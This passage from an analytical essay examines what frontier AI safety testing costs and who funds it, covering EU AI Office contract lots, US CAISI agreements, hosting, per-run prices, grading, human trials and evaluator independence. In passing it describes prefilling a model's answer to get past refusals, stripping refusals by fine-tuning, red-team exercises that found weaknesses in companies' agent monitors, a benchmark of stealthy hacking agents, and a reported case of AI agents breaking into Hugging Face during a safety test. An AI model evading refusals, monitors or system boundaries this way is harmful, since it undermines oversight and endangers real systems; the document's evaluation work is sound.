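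| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | €600,000 | Not known |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | €400,000 | Not known |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as bias and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | €400,000 | Technopolis Group |
| 6. Software for testing models as agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 | Not known |

The winners may have agreed to less than these amounts. The yearly figures assume that every lot runs for three years, as the two lots with known winners do.

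*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as FAR.AI's partners, with three subcontractors for threat modelling, CBRN expertise and evaluation engineering. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the sociotechnical work with four other organisations and academics from Leiden and Oxford, under a contract that runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice that spells out developers' duties under the Act.

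The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the notice for the tender, sets out similar tasks for the first five lots:

- Hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm, and propose thresholds for deciding when the risk is too high.
- Build new tests that stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same scheme.
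- Write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments.
- Carry out complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and uplift trials.
- Brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and ways of eliciting abilities.

The sixth contractor supplies software, help with cloud computing and a method for running agentic tests in any domain.

In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI would not share its thresholds for biology. If the Commission publishes the thresholds drawn up for it, outsiders would at least have something to compare a developer's judgement with.

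### What the lots say about the price of a test

Cyber received the most money, two-thirds more than manipulation, which seems reasonable because cyber testing requires building simulated networks and replacing tasks as models learn to solve them. The amounts are round and fairly close together, which suggests that officials divided a fixed budget rather than adding up the costs of particular tests. They are therefore better evidence of the Commission's priorities than of what testing each domain costs.

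The separate sixth lot, for agent software, also distorts the comparison. Cyber and loss of control depend heavily on agentic tests, so the sixth lot probably covers part of their cost. The manipulation budget of €400,000 a year looks low for a domain that needs human participants. It also has to cover workshops, new tests and briefings, so the contractor is unlikely to run a large trial for every new model.

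A lot's value does not give the price of testing one model, because the contractor builds tests once and uses them on an unknown number of models, and some of its tasks, such as the briefings, involve no testing. Suppose half of the €1.8 million CBRN lot pays for evaluations. The average would be €300,000 per model if the AI Office had three models tested in three years, and €90,000 if it had ten. Both figures are illustrations, and an average also hides the difference in cost between a quick automated test and an uplift trial.

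SecureBio (2026) gives some idea of which work is one-off and which recurs. SecureBio's tasks are to supply tests it already has (including the virology test it used on gpt-oss), write new ones for neglected biological threats, measure how experts perform on them, and build software for running them on each new model. The Commission gets a finished virology test without paying the full cost of writing it, so a tester starting from nothing would have to spend more.

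The Commission's own staff are a further cost. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings for contract staff in the office's enforcement team during 2027, subject to the budget. At €80,000 a year each for pay and overheads, an illustrative assumption, 40 people would cost €3.2 million a year, compared with about €3 million a year for all six lots together. Not all the new staff would work on testing, but these contracts need people who can specify the work, judge the results and decide what to do about them.

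### What European law asks of developers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Act itself does not require an outside evaluator.

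The code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip this outside testing if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could matter a good deal because people with the right skills are scarce.

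The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the models pose systemic risk. It also applies to companies outside the EU, including Chinese developers, that put their models on the European market.

However, the compute threshold may miss some models that concern evaluators. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, training would have used about 7.6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would have to justify doing so.

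The provider pays for its own evaluations and for any outside evaluator it hires, while the Commission pays for tests it orders itself. Under the code, signatories should also give some independent evaluators free access after release, which they can do by publishing the weights. This costs an open-weight developer almost nothing, but the evaluators then have to find the computing power to run the model.

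Under the articles that the Commission cites in its tender, the AI Office can monitor compliance and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can ask a provider to reduce risks or restrict a model's availability. These articles do not require a developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before release. After release, the Commission can still intervene effectively with a closed model, but with an open-weight model it could only have the provider take down the official download. The contractors' work will therefore influence an open-weight release only if the AI Office gets the model early or the developer uses the same tests before release.

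### CAISI's agreements and contracts

CAISI belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In the spring of 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic had made such agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. CAISI looks mainly at cyber, biological and chemical risks.

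The Commerce Department said that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Estimating a cost per assessment would require knowing how extensive each one was, since a week of cyber tests and a months-long biology study would each count as one. The total also doesn't show how many of the models were open-weight. CAISI has published assessments of several Chinese open-weight models, and NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. Once the weights of such a model are released, CAISI needs computers to test it more than it needs an agreement with the developer.

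The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can presumably withdraw if it dislikes the results, although it might not want to offend a government that is also a large customer. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI models during procurement. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and bills to give it one had not passed when the new agreements were announced.

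CAISI also has agreements to buy expertise from five organisations: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced the agreements in August 2025. They have a total ceiling of $3 million and run for one year, with four optional one-year extensions. Signature Science (2025) explains that CAISI will issue individual orders under that ceiling, so most of the $3 million may never be spent.

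By late 2025 the government had committed $331,800 to SecureBio, or 11% of the agreement's ceiling, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. This is one of the few published sums that a government has committed to a named evaluator. The agreement covers developing evaluations that CAISI can use many times, so the sum isn't the price of a single test. If CAISI spent the whole ceiling evenly over five years, it would spend $600,000 a year. That is close to the yearly amount for the EU's CBRN lot, though the European contractors also have to cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

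### The hidden costs of hosting an open-weight model

A tester that downloads an open-weight model still has to run it somewhere. On 24 February 2026 NIST published a notice asking which companies could do this for CAISI. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a revised version from 10 March, explains that President Trump's AI Action Plan gives CAISI the task of evaluating frontier models, including open-weight ones, for national security risks. The notice gives no budget, but its requirements show what a tester pays for beyond processor time. The first seven were already in the February version:

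- The host must support new models within a few business days of their release. It can promise that only if it has spare processors and engineers free to adapt its software to an unfamiliar design. The customer pays for that readiness in some form, even in a month when nobody releases anything important.
- It must have a checklist for confirming that each model runs correctly, including its reasoning and use of tools. Someone has to write the reference tests, run them and trace any differences. A mistake by the host could be as hard to notice as the one in Singapore's maths test.
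- It must handle many requests at once without CAISI reserving all the capacity beforehand. At UK AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, ten attempts at The Last Ones cost only $460, but running them at the same time takes many processors for a short period. The host then has to find other work for them.
- It must keep a large selection of models available and load others on request. Testers need old models for comparison, including ones that have few other users, and Kimi K2.5 alone takes up about 500 gigabytes.
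- It must not retain any data from the tests. This protects secret questions, but the host then has no records to consult when a run fails, and CAISI's staff have to do more of the diagnosis.
- It must be reliable. An interruption can end a long agentic run halfway, after which the tester either pays to repeat it or risks counting a technical fault as a failure by the model.
- It must charge a price in line with the rest of the industry. Ordinary customers don't ask for all the other things on the list, so a host that provides them will either want more money or have to absorb the difference.

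The March revision added three requirements that are important for safety testing. One is access without the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's replies. A tester who controls the raw text can write the opening of the model's answer, which is an easy way to get past some refusals.

Another addition is direct access to the processors for any kind of work, whereas the February list covered only running models as they are. NIST does not mention fine-tuning, but this access would let CAISI remove a model's refusals or train it further on dangerous material. That makes the service much more useful for estimating the worst someone could do with the weights. It probably also makes the service more expensive, since CAISI's experiments would occupy whole machines that the host could otherwise share among customers.

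The last addition is a set of security conditions that require the host to meet federal standards for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, use approved encryption and keep all processing and storage in the United States. These conditions rule out some of the cheapest suppliers. Hansen, a reporter for MeriTalk, notes that NIST was also considering whether to reserve the competition for small businesses. A small company might struggle to keep enough processors free for a sudden burst of testing on a model with trillions of parameters.

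NIST expected to ask for price quotations by the end of March and to award a contract by the end of June 2026, but its notice was market research and did not commit NIST to buying anything. It is unclear whether NIST signed a contract, or for how much. UK AISI used commercial hosts for GLM-5.2, so a government tester can manage without a dedicated host, although a publicly available service may not offer direct access to processors or guarantee that it keeps no data.

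The arrangement is also meant for models that are already available. To test a model before releasing its weights, the developer would have to trust CAISI's host with it or run the tests on its own machines.

### The American framework and its exemption

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI. It asks companies to share powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials completed a framework for this in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a set of voluntary cybersecurity tests for the most advanced American models.

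The framework does not apply to open-weight models, according to three unnamed people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American AI companies about the exemption at a closed meeting on 4 August. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption covers American models as well as the Chinese ones on which some of the coverage concentrated.

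The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is therefore unclear what would happen if an American company sold online access to a model before releasing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The government might treat the model as closed until the release, or as exempt from the start.

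Officials have not publicly explained the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that regulation would harm the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. This is an argument against compulsory rules and doesn't explain why a voluntary programme should leave out one type of model. The framework's focus may better explain the exemption. Sources told Dahlkamp and colleagues that it concentrates on the top products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. With limited staff, it makes sense to test the most dangerous models first, and Kimi K3, for example, was well behind those products at hacking.

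A model behind the frontier can still be harmful, and its developer cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. MacCarthy also wants the federal review to cover open-weight models. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if its open competitors faced more checks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says open models are good for AI's development and security. Nvidia gains when people use open models because it sells the chips that run them.

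The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models. A company in Beijing was unlikely to give the US government its unreleased weights, and CAISI can test them once they are public. The exemption matters more for American developers such as Reflection AI, because the government could have invited them to submit models early and they might well have agreed. Including them would have added only a modest cost if the government had used a short screening test and kept its longer evaluations for the models that did well on it.

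### Who pays and who decides

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Published money for government testing | €9.08 million tender | Up to $3 million for chemical and biological evaluations |
| Hazards with a published amount | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation, sociotechnical | Chemical and biological |
| Developer's own evaluations | Legal duty for models with systemic risk, at the developer's expense | Voluntary under the federal framework, at the developer's expense |
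| Who chooses the evaluator | The Commission for its own tests, the developer for the rest | CAISI for its own tests, the developer for the rest |
| Power over a release | The Commission can restrict a model's availability | None through the voluntary framework |

The American column understates what the US government spends, because CAISI does much of its cyber work with its own staff, whose cost doesn't appear in a contract for outside services. Even so, the EU has set money aside to test for manipulation and loss of control, while the published American contracts and the August framework concentrate on weapons and hacking. An American developer that wanted an outside test of its model's persuasiveness would probably have to pay for it.

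In both systems, developers choose the evaluators for the tests they pay for, which gives evaluators a reason to please them. The European code makes this conflict of interest more common because it creates demand for evaluators whom developers choose and presumably pay. Tests ordered by the Commission or CAISI avoid the conflict but cover fewer models.

SecureBio works for both governments, and it also tested gpt-oss at OpenAI's request. Sharing its virology test saves a lot of money, because expert questions are expensive to write and the same answers can be compared across many models. But if the Commission, CAISI and a developer all get a reassuring score from that test, their scores are much weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Part of the EU's budget for new private tests would therefore be well spent on biology questions written by a different team.

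## Published costs of computing, staff and human participants

The European and American contracts each cover several kinds of work over several years, so they don't give the price of a single test. Researchers who run public benchmarks publish better figures for computing costs, sometimes to the cent. Figures for the cost of people's time are scarcer. Evaluators sometimes report their hours but rarely their pay, so any estimate in dollars has to assume an hourly rate.

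### What one run costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents on public tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is an average of about $1.84 per run.

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) cost much less. It tested whether AI hacking agents can exploit a weakness without giving themselves away through actions such as copying a stolen password into a public file. Eight models worked on 14 simulated web services. The 771 usable runs cost $345.42, or 45 cents each, including automated grading. The costs in this table exclude grading.

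| Model | Usable runs | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 119 | $0.27 | $0.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | $0.29 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | $0.31 | $0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | $0.71 | $1.12 |

The last column is closer to what an attacker would pay, because failed runs cost money too.

The $345 does not include Dawson and Wood's time or, apparently, the runs that failed for technical reasons. When they first tested GPT-5.6 Sol through a reseller, a content filter interfered and 50 of 70 runs produced no actions. They had to repeat the work through OpenAI's own service, with special access for cyber research. They gave up on Claude Opus 5, which refused every task, and on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which failed to start in 87% of runs. An evaluator who needs closed models for comparison may spend more on staff time getting them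 working than on the runs.

### Why the bills differ so much

Most developers charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes:

cost of a run = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. A run with the same number of input and output tokens on each model would cost at least 150 times as much on Claude Opus 4.1.

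The cost of input tokens rises faster than the length of the task, because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step. If each step adds k tokens to the record, an agent that takes n steps reads about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens per step, 50 steps use about 1.3 million input tokens and 100 steps use about 5.1 million. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the input cost, from $19 to $76 at Claude Opus 4.1's price. Real bills grow more slowly, because many developers discount text the model has just processed and the evaluator's software can condense the record.

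Longer runs of the same model can cost much more. One short StealthBench run of GLM-5.2 cost 27 cents, while UK AISI estimated that the model's 100-million-token attempt at a simulated company network cost $46, about 170 times as much.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) estimates what three tests cost at April 2025 prices. Its authors maintain a public collection of more than 70 tests.

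| Test | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
| GAIA Level 3 (long tasks for a general assistant) | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |

These prices are a year and a half old and the models are out of date, but the relative costs are still informative. GPT-4.5, the closed model, cost 75 to 135 times as much as DeepSeek-R1. Of the two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 cost almost twice as much as Llama on the science questions but less on the other two tests. Price per token alone can't explain that difference, so the models must have used different amounts of text. An evaluator who budgets for a new model from its price list could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

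The software around the model also has a large effect on cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a $22,000 study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups. Spending more does not reliably improve the score. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. In HAL, asking models to reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most cases.

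UK AISI, however, found that scores on a simulated network were still rising at 100 million tokens. The two findings can both be true, because extra tokens are useful in a long attack but often aren't in a short task. An evaluator can find out whether extra tokens help on its test by first trying several settings on a few tasks.

Tests of a model's ability to do AI research, which matter for assessing its autonomy, add a cost because the model has to train other models. METR's RE-Bench has seven of these tasks, each lasting up to eight hours on one to six H100 chips. Running all seven once takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, or $140 to $840 at $2.50 an hour, plus the cost of running the model being tested. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent.

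### How many repeats are worth paying for

HAL's $40,000 paid for one attempt at each task. Eight attempts would have cost about $320,000. Abbas and colleagues use a rule for deciding when further attempts stop being worthwhile. A test score is uncertain partly because the model may do better or worse on the same task next time, and partly because other tasks might have been easier or harder. Repeats reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. With N tasks and K attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is roughly:

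√((B + W/K) / N)

B is how much the success rate varies between tasks, and W is how much the result varies between attempts at the same task. Once W/K is much smaller than B, more attempts at each task add little precision.

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, with plausible values of 0.10 for B and 0.12 for W. One attempt per task gives a standard error of 7.4 percentage points, five attempts give 5.6 and ten give 5.3. Going from five attempts to ten therefore doubles the cost of running the test but reduces the error by only 0.3 points. Running 80 tasks five times each would cost the same as running 40 tasks ten times and reduce the error to 3.9 points, though someone would have to write the extra 40 tasks. The international network likewise found that ten attempts at its hacking challenges gave hardly more certainty than five.

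The rule applies to average scores. Further attempts remain useful for much longer when the aim is to find rare successes.

Evaluators can also cut costs by running fewer tasks. On written questions, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best method cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. It keeps only the tasks that earlier models solved 30–70% of the time. This works for ranking models but is a poor choice for testing dangerous abilities, because it drops the tasks that no model has yet solved, and a new model's first success on one of those may be the most important result of the test.

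Sharing results would save money without this drawback. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that laboratories, universities and auditors keep paying for the same runs because most publish only a final score, and it promotes a common format for full records. Evaluators could use this format freely for software tasks, but they would have to be more careful with biology and hacking, where a full record may contain a secret question or a working attack.

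### Buying access or renting processors

Evaluators pay per token when they use an API and by the hour when they rent processors, including hours when nothing is running. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* converts H100-hours to dollars at an assumed rate of $2.50. At that rate, a server with eight H100s costs $20 an hour, or $3,360 a week.

One such server can hold Kimi K2.5, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, more than two of these servers can hold. Three would cost $60 an hour, or about $10,000 a week. Dawson and Wood paid $28.71 for all 99 of their K3 runs, about the price of half an hour on those three servers.

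Renting servers is competitive with paying for an API only if the evaluator keeps them busy. The $46 that UK AISI estimated for a long GLM-5.2 run would rent an eight-processor server for 2.3 hours. To match the API price, a server able to hold the model would have to process 100 million tokens in that time, or about 12,000 a second. It might manage that with many runs at once, because most of the tokens are earlier text it has already processed. A single run would probably be too slow.

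Evaluators often rent processors for reasons other than price, since an ordinary API is not enough for altering the model or keeping the test questions secret. It would make sense for many evaluators to buy API access for the standard tests and comparison models, then rent processors for a week or two to test the altered versions.

### Expert hours

SecureBio has published one of the few accounts of how long experts spend testing a model. It had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three staff members with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total questioning the models by hand. At $120 an hour, a rate assumed here for skilled technical work, their time would cost about $2,640.

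The figure is low because it covers only the conversations. SecureBio also ran four sets of written questions at least ten times each, a 542-prompt refusal test, and two sets of agentic tasks. It then interpreted the results and wrote the report. The experts could work quickly because the tests and the scores of earlier models already existed.

In twenty-two hours, SecureBio also did not systematically try to break the model's safeguards, and could not say whether a determined user would get past them. OpenAI had switched off the external filter, but the model still refused many virology questions, so the experts could not fully test its knowledge of their specialities. With an open-weight model, they could have used a version with refusals removed and learned more in the same time.

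Testing a company's defences takes longer. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises found new weaknesses. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. For OpenAI's system, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, each spent three weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks and $120 an hour, the work cost about $14,400 for Anthropic's system and $28,800 for OpenAI's.

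The hourly rate of $120 comes from a security company's estimate for a consultant and equals about $240,000 a year for full-time work. It may be too low for the best evaluators. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI laboratories. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says that assessing a laboratory's safety arguments takes people who could work there, and that rising pay at AI companies limits whom METR can hire.

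### Building tests and timing people

Even adapting an existing test takes weeks. Abbas and colleagues organise volunteers into groups that run for five weeks, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. The engineers rewrite published tests for Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. Before coding, each engineer writes a plan, which the manager and another volunteer review. Volunteers check each other's versions in pairs.

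Volunteers then run a leading model to check whether it scores within five percentage points of the published result. Deviations are fairly common, often because the original authors did not publish their exact settings. Volunteers who cannot afford a full run use a random sample costing at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the questions. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample can miss rare but important cases. Someone also has to repeat the manual checks whenever the test changes.

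All this effort goes into tests that someone else designed. Writing new ones costs more, particularly when the evaluator also needs to know how well people do on them. For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. Each attempt took up to eight hours, for a total of at most 568 hours, or about $68,000 at $120 an hour. One pass by a model needs at most $840 of processor time, but METR can reuse the human results for later models.

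The cost of timing people on tasks rises in proportion to the length of the tasks, which must get longer as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes software projects that would take people weeks and that current agents can complete. METR has also studied what it might be like to work with models that can do 200-hour tasks. Paying one person $120 an hour to attempt a 200-hour task would cost $24,000, and a single attempt does not show how much times vary between people. Evaluators are therefore likely to rely more on estimates of how long tasks would take, which are cheaper but harder to check.

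### Human and automated grading

Someone has to judge the record that a long agentic run produces. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025), by staff at the security company dreadnode, compared human graders with language models at this job. The records came from an agent based on GPT-4.1 that had tried to take over part of a simulated office network of five Windows machines, and they averaged 138 actions each. Experienced human testers and 13 language models answered the same yes-or-no questions about each record, such as whether the agent had stayed away from an off-limits account.

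Caldwell and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well graders agreed with the humans. The score combines the share of a grader's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. A perfect grader scores 1, and random answers scored 0.49.

| Grader | F1 score | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | $8.95 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | $1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | $0.82 |
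| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | $14.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | $0.16 |

The company assumed that a human grader earns $120 an hour and calculated that Claude 3.5 Haiku was 115 times cheaper. This implies that a person would take about 47 minutes to grade each record, at a cost of about $94. The most expensive model was not the best grader, and a cheap one performed fairly close to the best.

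The study used only three records, and every model graded each one five times. The overall scores also hide serious weaknesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best overall, scored only 0.50 on questions about whether the agent had avoided detection, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.88. Some weaker models looked at a handful of the 138 actions, didn't see the forbidden account and concluded that the agent had never touched it. Graders that skim are least reliable at confirming that something did not happen, which safety reviewers often need to know. The models were consistent from one grading to the next, so a majority vote among repeats would not correct such mistakes.

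StealthBench used three models as graders. They agreed unanimously on 677 of 770 records, and all 2,310 verdicts cost $62.30, or less than three cents each. But no human expert checked the verdicts, and all three graders were among the eight models under test. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because an automated judge in the institutes' joint exercises consistently erred on the lenient side.

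At 15 minutes per record, an assumption that allows for StealthBench's shorter runs, a person would take about 193 hours to grade all 770 records. That would cost $23,100, or 67 times the entire published bill. Checking only the 93 records on which the models disagreed would take 23 hours and cost about $2,800. An evaluator could also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to estimate how often all three models make the same mistake.

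Even simple automatic scoring needs this kind of check. In one customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. On two of HAL's benchmarks, about 40% of runs hit a fault in the test environment. HAL has stopped adding new models for now so it can work on reliability. The grader's price can also matter as much as the model's. Grading one PaperBench attempt costs $66 with a small model and about $830 with a larger one, twice the cost of the attempt itself.

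### Trials with people

Only an uplift trial can directly show whether a model helps a beginner do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks resembling the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

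The result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 430 people per group, or 860 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who finish. That is more than five times as many people as took part. The intermediate tasks are more informative because more people completed them.

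Assuming each participant works 40 hours at $25 an hour, wages would come to $153,000 for the 153 participants and $860,000 for a trial with 860 people. Laboratory space, materials, supervisors, safety checks and the researchers' salaries would be extra.

Time is an even bigger obstacle than money. The trial ran for a summer and its results came out about half a year later, when newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Developers are unlikely to hold back a model's weights for that long, so evaluators can't realistically run such a trial for each release. They can use such trials to learn how well scores on written tests predict success in the laboratory, and apply what they learn to many models.

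Persuasion trials are quicker, because each participant may need only a few minutes online. A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, from UK AISI and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more convincing, because giving money away is harder than telling a researcher you have changed your mind.

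A simple persuasion trial needs many people but little time from each. To detect a shift of three points on a 100-point opinion scale, when answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an evaluator needs about 1,090 people in each of two groups. At an assumed $5 per person, the participants would cost roughly $11,000. A comparison with skilled human persuaders would cost considerably more, because the evaluator has to pay the persuaders for their time in every conversation. The EU's budget of about €400,000 a year for work on manipulation could still pay for several simple trials, if staff and ethical review did not use up most of it.

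### Why a yearly budget gives no price per model

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had estimated that each of its three main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The new commitments are nearly five times the combined total of about $15 million, but donors may pay them over several years.

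Some of METR's earlier money came through Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop ways of testing models before release. RAND's *Canary* page lists the main funder as the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run from the conference organisation TED, but gives no amount. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and runs its own benchmarks, reports on its *Support us* page that it received $22.7 million in general support from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after a separate $600,000 for computing in July. The $600,000 would pay for 15 studies the size of HAL's, or not quite two if each task were run eight times.

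Dividing such sums by the number of models tested overstates the cost of testing each one, because the sums also cover other work. METR's list of updates includes two summaries of evaluations before release in 2026 up to early November, one for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Claude Opus 5.5. Dividing $71 million by two gives an implausibly high $35.5 million per model. Between March and June, METR tested one model before release, but it also assessed risks across four AI companies, released software for running large numbers of tests, surveyed how far AI is automating research, and reviewed the companies' own risk reports.

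The division can also understate the cost of testing. AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use, which doesn't appear in its spending, but an evaluator without that help would have to pay for it. METR's projects also share general costs such as security. No single test caused the security spending, but METR could not hold unreleased models' results without it. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

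The same objection applies to public money, such as the EU's six lots. To find out what a test costs, institutes would do better to record staff hours, tokens and processor time separately for each model. They could publish those figures without revealing anything about the test questions.

### Who pays, and what payment does to independence

The payment that OpenAI offers its outside assessors doesn't depend on their findings, but it may influence those who hope for another contract. OpenAI's published contract terms also let assessors use their work for non-commercial research and publication only if OpenAI approves the text in writing. Anything an unreleased model produces is confidential. For an open-weight model, that confidentiality ends on the day of release, but assessors still need OpenAI's approval to publish.

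According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its risk assessments, although the companies supply access and free tokens. METR is funded mainly by donations, including some from foundations and one from UK AISI, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It no longer accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Under an earlier policy, described in a fundraising post by Barnes, it accepted them up to a limit of half its funding, except from senior decision-makers. The stricter rule removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the free tokens still create one.

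An evaluator that turns down companies' money has to spend time raising it from donors, whose priorities can change. Few organisations could attract $71 million. A small team that refuses payment may be unable to do the work, so a rule against all payment could leave testing to a handful of well-funded groups. Having developers pay into a common fund, with someone else choosing the evaluators, would avoid part of the problem.

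Once an open-weight model is released, evaluators depend less on its developer because they can buy access elsewhere. A StealthBench run with Kimi K3, for example, cost 29 cents. Evaluators may still need help from closed developers, because the closed models used for comparison are more expensive.

### Short deadlines and rising bills

In July 2026, evaluators told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection with a usage cap, which they soon reached. Larger tests were also using more and more computing. Shorter access and larger tests make each other worse, because longer tests need more hours of access.

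Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber test, one in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, far more than running the test. A purchased flaw might also be hard to reuse, because the software's makers could fix it once they learned of it. Tests such as ExploitBench avoid this expense by using known flaws, but a model's training data may include descriptions of those flaws.

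The article includes only one developer's reply, reported second-hand by Canal. He said that a leading AI company had dismissed his concern and told him its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. This would save the purchase price, but the model would then be searching for weaknesses in software that people are using, with all the risks of an agent attacking a real system. The article came out a week after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test.

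Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says evaluators face the short deadlines and limited access because companies grant access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. His explanation fits closed models best, because the developer of an open-weight model controls access only until release.

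## A worked budget for one model at three depths of testing

The published prices are enough for a rough budget. Take an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K2.5, and one evaluator that tests it in all four hazard domains. For each domain:

cost = (B ÷ R) + (T × K × V × c) + (H × w) + P

- B is the cost of building the domain's tests, including any human baseline. R is the number of models the evaluator uses them on before they leak or become too easy.
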